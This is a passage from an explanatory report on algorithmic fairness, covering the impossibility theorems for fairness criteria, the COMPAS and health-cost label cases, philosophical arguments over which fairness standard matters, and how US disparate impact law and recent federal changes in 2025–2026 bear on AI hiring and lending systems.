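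ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* covered this research and traced the racial disparity in error rates to the test's design. The disparity is inevitable for an imperfect test designed to have equal predictive value across races. A test could instead have equal error rates, but a high-risk rating would then mean a different probability of reoffending for each race.

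### The theorem on scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no decisions, which depend on a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, meaning that suited people have the same average score in each group
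- balance for the negative class, meaning that unsuited people have the same average score in each group

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of suited people in it, so the average score equals the base rate. Let *x* be the average score of unsuited people and *y* the average score of suited people. Then

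(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. For group A, with *p* = 0.5, the equation becomes *x* + *y* = 1. For group B, with *p* = 0.3, it becomes 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution to both equations is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The calibrated score in the hiring example predicts imperfectly, and it fails both conditions. Suited applicants average 0.68 in A and 0.59 in B, and unsuited applicants average 0.32 in A and 0.18 in B.

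When base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many pairs of *x* and *y* satisfy them. All three conditions can then be met, for example by giving everyone the same score, though that is useless for choosing between people. Other scores may still violate the conditions. Perfect prediction would require everyone with the same recorded features to have the same outcome, which is hardly realistic for job performance or crime.

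If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. So when base rates differ, calibration also rules out equal average scores, which is the form demographic parity takes for scores.

Kleinberg and colleagues made no assumptions about how the scores are produced or where the data come from. The theorem therefore covers human judgement as well as software, and its base rates are those in whatever labels an auditor uses. If group B's lower base rate came entirely from managers' faulty reviews, the standards would conflict in the employer's records, even though a screen could in principle meet them all on the true outcomes.

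Similar conflicts arise outside classification. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves impossibility results for standards based on how much each group benefits from a scarce resource. Standards that all seem to require equally effective help are incompatible when they normalise the benefit differently.

### How close can a system come?

These theorems rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions. But this result gives no practical guide to what a tolerance of, say, five percentage points allows. Chouldechova found that even letting PPV differ by five points allowed a large range of possible error rates for Black defendants.

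Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied the question systematically. They first considered equal accuracy alongside equal false positive and false negative rates. If the base rates differ by *d* and each of the three measures may differ by up to γ, the share of all combinations of error rates that remain possible is

4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*².

With the 20-point gap in the hiring example and a tolerance of five points, this comes to 75%, but the figure is less impressive because it includes classifiers that do no better than chance. Predictive parity is harder to satisfy than equal accuracy. It has no similarly simple formula, so the researchers counted solutions by computer. They found many when the tolerance was five points and the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

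They then turned to real data: five datasets covering school tests, loans, diabetes and American census records, which gave 32 pairings of a prediction task and a protected attribute. For each pairing, an optimisation program looked for a set of people whose selection would nearly equalise PPV and both error rates, with 30% of those selected being mistakes. It repeated the search for different numbers of people selected. In only three of the 32 pairings did it find no solution at any number. Six of the pairings show what makes the difference:

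| Task and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected where a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (US), by sex | 44% and 49% | Any |
| Mathematics test (Ukraine), rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time to work (US), by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes (Bangladesh), by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German test (Ukraine), rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
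| Ukrainian test (Ukraine), by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

The hiring example shows why selecting fewer people helps. Suppose the employer has room for only 500 interviews. It picks 300 people at random from the 500 in group A who score 0.8. From group B it takes 175 of the 220 who score 0.8 and 25 of the 160 who score 0.4. The expected results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (suited) | 300 (240) | 200 (150) |
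| True positive rate | 48% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7% |
| PPV | 80% | 75% |

All three rates are within five points of each other, and the employer interviews 390 suited people. With 500 interviews and no fairness standard, it could interview at most 400, only 10 more. With these scores, however, it could not keep the rates this close if it held more than about 567 interviews, and the original screen selected 880 people.

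The result also depends on whether the tolerance is expressed as a difference or a ratio. A gap of five points is easy to achieve when the rates are low, but an unsuited applicant from A is still 1.7 times as likely to get an interview as one from B, not far from the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS. The three conditions also did not include demographic parity. Selection rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the original screen's 0.76.

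A more serious limit is that Bell and colleagues showed only that a suitable set of people exists. Their program used everyone's true outcome, which a real system has to predict. They do not show how to train a model to find such a set, and they mention only one earlier attempt at an algorithm for this. They also proved that dividing people into finer groups, such as by race and sex together, generally widens the largest difference in base rates and leaves fewer solutions.

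Sampling error is a reason not to insist on exact equality. Among 380 people selected from group B, the share who are suited could easily be five percentage points above or below its long-run value by chance. Ferrara argues that comparing measured gaps with a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and recommends statistical tests instead.

Meeting more standards can also leave people worse off. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness significantly harm certain subgroups. If the employer could hold 880 interviews but cut them to 500 to bring the rates closer together, a suited applicant's chance of an interview would fall from 80% to about 50% in both groups.

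### Is the conflict a product of unequal conditions?

Green argues that the conflict between standards becomes troubling because of two things outside the algorithm, and that researchers have wrongly looked for the problem inside it. Before the decision, an oppressed group is more likely to have the trait that counts against people, such as a high risk of arrest. After the decision, the institution punishes people who have that trait or denies them a benefit. Researchers who consider only the decision itself take both as given, so they can only choose between unsatisfactory standards.

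The first part of the argument follows from the theorems. If better schooling raised group B's base rate to 50%, the employer's existing screen would meet demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity with no change in its accuracy. For criminal justice, Green proposes reducing the racial gap in crime risk through education, welfare and affordable housing. Green accepts that the gap is partly real, not just a result of unequal policing, and attributes it to past and present discrimination.

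Perfect prediction is also questionable as an ideal. A flawless risk tool would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, yet it would send a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants to jail before trial. Green objects that this would appear fair while punishing Black communities for conditions others had imposed on them.

Remedies that come after the decision reduce the harm from errors but do not resolve the conflict between fairness standards. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that reoffending did not rise. Courts could also respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail. A false positive would then do far less harm, but false positive rates would still differ between groups.

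Green does not dispute the mathematics, and concedes that no single reform would completely solve the problems of pretrial detention. Most organisations that use these systems also can't make the reforms that would equalise base rates. For example, an employer that offers training still can't change the education this year's applicants have already had.

The standards can also conflict when the group with the worse base rate is not oppressed. ProPublica notes that women in Broward County had lower levels of crime than men, and that 48% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. COMPAS therefore failed predictive parity between the sexes. Correcting that would bring the same trade-off with error rates, although few people would attribute men's higher rate of offending to discrimination against men.

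## What reasons are there to prefer one standard to another?

When standards conflict, an organisation has to decide which to give up. Some reasons people offer for their choice depend on facts, above all on whether the recorded outcomes are accurate. Others depend on moral questions, such as whether an employer should make allowances for applicants whom the state provided with worse schools.

### Can the labels be trusted?

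Many disagreements about standards come from unstated disagreements about data, as Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. A university may want to admit students with potential, but it can only observe things like test scores. To design a fair procedure, it has to assume something about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

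- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements reflect the real qualities closely enough to compare any two people.
- "We're all equal" means that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large gap in the measurements comes from bias.

Friedler and colleagues proved that if the measurements are accurate, a procedure that treats people with similar records similarly will also treat truly similar people similarly, which is individual fairness. They also proved that if the groups are equal, a procedure that gives them equal results avoids discrimination even when the measurements are biased. They showed that each procedure fails under the other assumption, since equal results are unfair to the better-qualified group when the data are accurate, and treating similar records alike passes on any bias in the data.

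An organisation can look for evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African American students, so a gap in scores may not reflect a gap in ability. In the hiring example, suppose managers' reviews produced the figure of 300 suited people in group B. For the two groups to be equally suited, the managers would have had to overlook 200 of 500 suited people in B while judging A correctly. An employer could test whether that is plausible by having someone else reassess a sample. The truth may also lie between the two assumptions, because biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference.

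*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) applies these assumptions to the COMPAS dispute. It links equal false positive rates with the belief that the disparities come from structural bias, and calibration with the belief that they are benign. But biased labels can conceal unequal error rates, as with the suitable applicants whom managers overlooked. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can satisfy calibration or equalised odds and still preserve such a bias. Demographic parity is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use labels.

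### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a bad label is the American health care algorithm mentioned earlier. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their health and medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

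The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

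Cost was a poor measure of need because Black patients received less care. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

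They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label, and compared the patients in the top 3% of predicted risk:

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

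Any of these labels would have seemed reasonable, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Changing the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. This change did not require adding a fairness constraint or giving the model patients' race.

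An organisation therefore has reason to examine its label before it compares error rates or calibration. A method called AEquity may make this easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied it to the same problem of cost labels and reports that it could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But the method can only compare labels that have already been recorded, and employers rarely have a measure, comparable to a blood test, that doesn't depend on managers' opinions.

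### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

If the labels are sound, there is a case for a standard based on error rates, which the legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). A score that means the same thing for every group helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what to do, and the two kinds of mistake harm different people. Detaining a harmless defendant takes away her freedom, while releasing a dangerous one may endanger someone else. If the ratio of false positive to false negative rates differs between groups, the court may be balancing these harms differently for each. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool's errors tended to overrate Black defendants' risk and underrate white defendants'. Hellman treats such a difference as a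 reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are a poor guide even for this purpose. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. The threshold comes from the costs and benefits of the decision. A court that wants to do more good than harm, for example, should detain a defendant when

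probability of a crime ≥ cost of detention / value of preventing the crime.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk of committing a crime, whatever the defendant's race. But if risk is distributed differently across groups, using the same threshold for everyone will generally produce different error rates for those groups.

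The calibrated score in the hiring example shows how this happens. Assume that each applicant's score is the best available estimate of her chance of being suited. The employer applies one threshold to both groups, and then raises it:

| Threshold for everyone | Suited applicants selected, A | Suited applicants selected, B | Unsuited applicants selected, A | Unsuited applicants selected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
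| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 59% | 20% | 6% |

The screen meets equalised odds with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5, although the employer treats people with equal prospects equally in both cases. The results differ because 160 people in group B score 0.4, which is between the two thresholds, and nobody in group A scores in that range.

If an employer favoured group A, the least promising person selected from A would be less promising than the least promising person selected from B. Error rates can obscure this difference at the margin because they are averages over everybody, including people far from the threshold whose cases are easy. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) therefore measures how far a classifier's decisions depart from those that a single threshold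 would produce.

Enforcing equal error rates can also harm people without helping anyone. With the threshold at 0.5, the employer could equalise the true positive rates by rejecting about 133 people from A who score 0.8, but this would not give anyone in B an interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones. Rejecting those 133 people would address only a comparative complaint.

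This argument weakens the case for inferring bias from unequal error rates. It also applies to Hellman's ratio, which at the higher threshold is 1 in group A and about 0.15 in group B. But the gap could still be worth investigating. Of the 160 people who score 0.4, 64 are suited and 96 are not, and the employer can't tell which. If it could distinguish them with a better interview or work sample, it could select the 64 and restore the true positive rate in B to 80% without making more mistakes. A single threshold treats people equally given what the employer knows, but an employer may know much less about one group than about another.

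Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a calibrated score can still exclude people unfairly, as it would if a bank calculated risk from neighbourhood alone and ignored income and credit history. They also concede that a single threshold for everyone may be wrong when decisions have wider effects, for example when a diverse student body benefits every student, or when detention does more harm to one group than to another.

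Holding everyone to the same risk threshold may also require using a protected attribute. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that used one cutoff score for everyone would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men. Anyone who prefers calibration within groups may have to give up fairness through unawareness.

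### Hedden's coins

Philosophers have asked whether all the conflicting standards matter. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that talk of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both capture something important, and argues that equal false positive rates do not. Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, claiming that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical standard that could be necessary for fairness.

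Hedden imagines that everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method would predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.

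Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room has ten people whose coins land heads, so the base rates are equal:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
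| True positive rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Ratio of false positive to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |

The algorithm is fair but fails demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and Hellman's ratio, so none of these standards can be necessary for fairness. The example does not rule out calibration, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. The theorems on conflicting standards would then matter less, since most of those standards would not be requirements of fairness.

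The example is deliberately unlike real life. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and the room has no effect on their coins, whereas race and sex can affect both the features a system uses and the outcomes it predicts. Hedden replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. Even if the argument succeeds, unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's view. The argument also doesn't show that calibration is sufficient, since fairness may restrict which features a system uses as well.

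Calibration can also conflict with the requirement that an algorithm ignore group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all the coins in room A had a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated score would then have to use the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the other requirement.

A published reply, *People Are Not Coins* (2022), argues that the coin example doesn't cover most systems in use. A coin's label describes that coin alone, but a hiring system judges an applicant from data about other people who resemble her. The paper's own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the standards are not necessary for every system, but argues that some may still be necessary for the most common kinds. This is a real gap in the analogy, because when a system judges people by how others like them behaved,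 the way its mistakes fall on different groups may raise a question of fairness that the coins do not. But the reply claims only that some standards might be necessary, and a defender of equalised odds would still have to explain why accurate predictions from group data must have equal error rates.

Hedden's argument also covers only predictions, so fairness may still require changes elsewhere. A court could keep an accurate risk score but set different thresholds for different groups, or a government could reform the conditions that led to the difference in risk. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore support demographic parity in decisions.

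### Past injustice and equal selection rates

There is a moral case for demographic parity even when the labels are correct. Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also mean that the organisation should decide as if the groups didn't differ, even though they may differ now, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. If group B's lower base rate comes from bad schools, an employer who takes this view has a reason to select both groups at the same rate.

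Standards based on separation can't address this concern, because they take the present outcome as given. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a lender that satisfies equal opportunity: among people who would repay, it approves the same share of disabled and non-disabled people. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and equal opportunity doesn't correct for that. However, Roemer's principle doesn't specify when in life people become responsible for their own results. A university that admits 18-year-olds has a stronger reason to make allowances for bad schooling than a hospital that is hiring a surgeon.

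The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores qualifications. Kusner and Loftus note that it would make little sense to demand equal arrest rates for men and women for violent crime, since men commit far more of it. *The Fairness Field Guide* adds that the standard lets an organisation swap false negatives for false positives as if they were equally bad. Another objection is that it allows careless selection, as described earlier.

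The hiring example helps to separate these objections. Suppose the employer must select 440 people from each group instead of using the original screen:

| Method | Suited, A | Suited, B | Suited in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen (500 from A, 380 from B) | 400 | 240 | 640 |
| Equal numbers, highest scores in both groups | 352 | 252 | 604 |
| Equal numbers, random choice in B | 352 | 132 | 484 |

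Most of the harm from demographic parity comes from careless selection. With careful selection, the employer selects 36 fewer suited people under demographic parity, a drop of about 6%. The objection about qualifications remains, because the employer rejects 60 people from A who each have an 80% chance of being suited and selects 60 from B who each have a 20% chance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight past injustice deserves, and on whether the rejected people from A should bear the burden of correcting it.

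Friedler and colleagues also answer part of the complaint about carelessness. An employer that invites weak minority candidates to interviews only to reject them later may achieve parity in invitations but will not achieve it in jobs, so measuring the final decision would expose this tactic. That measure would not catch an employer that hired people from one group at random.

### Effects after the decision

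People who want to repair past injustice also need to know whether a standard leaves the disadvantaged group better off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays a bank loan and falls if she defaults, and people who are refused a loan are unaffected on average. Under these assumptions, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lower the disadvantaged group's average score, even when a bank that only maximised profit would have raised it.

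To see how, treat the calibrated scores in the hiring example as chances of repaying a loan. Suppose that repayment raises a person's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan then helps the borrower on average only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank lends to everyone whose chance is at least 70%, which includes 500 people in group A and 220 in group B. It then considers lending to more people in B to match either A's true positive rate or its selection rate:

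| Rule | Loans to B | Repaid | Average change in score across B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 220 | 176 | +6.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 380 | 240 | −3.0 |
| Demographic parity | 500 | 264 | −15.6 |

The extra loans go to people who will probably default. The bank could avoid this harm by cutting its lending to A instead, but then nobody in B would gain.

The ranking depends on the assumed effects. If repayment added 150 points and default subtracted 75, the average changes would be +23.1, +25.5 and +21.9, and equal opportunity would be best for group B. Liu and colleagues propose choosing loans by their expected effect on the borrower. A bank doing this would lend more to the disadvantaged group than the most profitable policy would, but would stop before lending to people unlikely to benefit. It would need a good estimate of those effects, which is harder to obtain than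 a selection rate.

The assumption about how refusal affects people also matters. Liu and colleagues say that a refused application may slightly lower a credit score, but far less than a default would. In other settings, a wrongful refusal can seriously damage someone's later chances. For example, a suitable applicant who can't get a first job can't gain the experience that the next employer will ask for. Counting that loss would make a higher selection rate look better.

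The result can reverse over a longer period. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending over time, starting from 301,526 American credit scores. With no fairness rule, the advantaged group became much better off while the disadvantaged group stagnated. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but both groups and the lender were eventually better off. Both this simulation and the model of Liu and colleagues rely on assumptions about how a loan changes a borrower's prospects, and neither study followed real borrowers to check them. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but warn that imposing equal error rates or equal selection rates could make matters worse.

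## What do discrimination laws require of an AI system?

Lawmakers have settled part of the dispute over standards, but no discrimination statute in the United States, the EU or the UK requires equalised odds, calibration or any other standard as researchers define it. Most of these statutes don't mention software, so the same rules apply to an employer's résumé-screening software as to its written tests.

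Direct discrimination law resembles a counterfactual test because it depends on whether a person would have got a better decision if she had belonged to another group. Disparate impact law starts by comparing groups' selection rates, but an organisation can defend a gap by giving a good enough reason for it. The law would require demographic parity if no reason were good enough, and would prohibit little except disguised direct discrimination if any plausible reason were. American lawyers spent much of 2026 arguing about how good a reason the law should require.

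### Duke Power and the three-step test

American disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. This was surprising, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. The Supreme Court held that the company's intent didn't matter. It reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, so a requirement that shut out Black workers had to be related to job performance.

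The Court narrowed this rule in 1989 in *Wards Cove*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were not white, and most of the staff in other jobs were. The Court ruled that these figures proved nothing by themselves, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. It also made the workers, not the employer, bear the burden of persuading a court about the employer's justification. Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

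1. The worker or applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

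In the hiring example, applicants from group B could name the screen as the practice they are challenging and cite its impact ratio of 0.76, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. The employer could reply that the screen passes 80% of suited applicants and only 20% of unsuited ones, which is good evidence that it is job-related if the labels for who is suited are sound.

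The third step might then decide the case. Suppose that a work-sample test costs the same as the screen and gives these results:

| | Original screen, A | Original screen, B | Work sample, A | Work sample, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants selected | 400 | 240 | 385 | 255 |
| Unsuited applicants selected | 100 | 140 | 85 | 155 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 47% | 41% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
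| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 17% | 22% |

Both methods select 640 suited and 240 unsuited people, so the employer loses nothing by changing. The work sample raises the impact ratio to 0.87. The original screen meets equalised odds and the work sample does not, but an employer that refused to switch could still lose in court, because equal error rates do not in themselves count in its favour under disparate impact law.

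Title VII does not simply require demographic parity. It does not require employers to give a group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance. It also forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out the separate thresholds used in Hardt, Price and Srebro's method. Equal final results are not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave candidates for promotion a written exam that 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who failed the exam could still sue, because the statute protects individuals and the exam had excluded them from promotion. An AI screen at the start of a hiring process therefore needs its own justification,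 regardless of the results of later rounds.

### Disparate treatment and the Constitution

The Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" in Title VII's ban on disparate treatment as a but-for test: the employer is liable if the person would have got the job but for her race or sex. This test is close to counterfactual fairness, but a court normally compares the applicant with someone from another group who has the same qualifications, instead of asking what her own qualifications would have been had her race or sex been different. A screen that rejects a woman for a weak exam result from a bad school can be counterfactually unfair without treating her differently because of her race.

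The ban also protects majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule, used by some lower courts, that placed an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs. An employer that lowered the threshold for group B to close the 12-point gap would therefore risk a claim from rejected applicants in group A.

Courts and other public bodies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which is narrower than Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not invalid merely because it affects more people of one race than another. A challenger has to prove a discriminatory purpose. A defendant challenging COMPAS could not rely on ProPublica's figures alone, and would have to show that officials adopted or kept the tool at least partly because of its unequal error rates.

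### The federal retreat since 2025

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and to review the rules that supported it. Several agencies have since changed their rules or stopped enforcing them.

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, such as those of many hospitals and universities. It did so arguing that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private people could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended mainly on the federal government. In March 2026 the Labor Department sent the White House a final rule to cut back its own anti-discrimination regulations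 for government programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long recognised disparate impact claims in its regulations. Under a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the bureau now holds that the act doesn't authorise such claims. A lender still may not refuse someone because of her race, but the bureau will no longer object to a neutral credit model only because it rejects one group more often. Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them.

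In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. Scott, a House Democrat, wrote to its chair, Andrea Lucas, accusing the commission of abandoning its duty under the statute. Lucas had meanwhile asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not.

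### The Justice Department's constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or press others to do so. It argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that could be liable for that impact alone would have a strong incentive to monitor the racial results of its hiring and adjust them. The office considers adjusting them for that reason to be race discrimination, and it concludes that the commission's approach works as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

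Its main illustration is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. It also relies on two later Supreme Court decisions. In 2015 the Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court read the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way, using disparate impact to "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*.

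It doesn't ask courts to strike the statute down. Instead, it proposes three corrections, one for each step of the test:

| Step | Commission's approach under its 1978 guidelines | Justice Department's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | If the whole selection process has an adverse impact, the employer looks for the part responsible | The worker must identify the practice from the start and prove that it, not some outside factor, caused the gap |
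| Business necessity | The employer usually proves it with a formal validation study | The practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid aim, and tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related |
| Alternative practice | The employer considers alternatives as part of its validation study | The worker must prove that the alternative works just as well and costs no more |

The second correction matters most for AI. The 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC issued with three other agencies, tell employers how to validate a selection method. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test contains a fair sample of the job's tasks, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method, and objects that typical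 employers can't understand them. Under the Office's reading, an employer would not need to study an AI screen before using it, and a practice would be unlawful only if it had no plausible connection to the job.

The office presumes that certain requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in the Duke Power case. The presumption can be overcome, but under the office's standard the company could have argued that a diploma was at least plausibly useful.

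The first correction is also hard to reconcile with that case. In the hiring example, the difference in base rates accounts for the whole 12-point gap, so the employer could blame an outside factor such as bad schools. Duke Power could have said the same about its diploma rule. The company was liable because the rule made unequal schooling lead to unequal jobs, and the company had no good reason for it.

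For the third step, the office takes the words "equally effective" from *Wards Cove* and a 1988 opinion that only some of the justices joined. Title VII ties the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The office's reading would defeat the claim whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable. In the example, a claim based on the work-sample test would succeed only if nobody could reasonably doubt the test's figures.

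### The critics' answer

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes the dispute, including their main arguments, in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel describes Title VII as a ban on acting from certain motives. The critics point out that since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which describes an effect. The 1991 amendment also supports them, because in it Congress codified a test that doesn't mention intent. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that Congress acquiesced in the Duke Power ruling, but replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. However, the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that there was no such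 intent.

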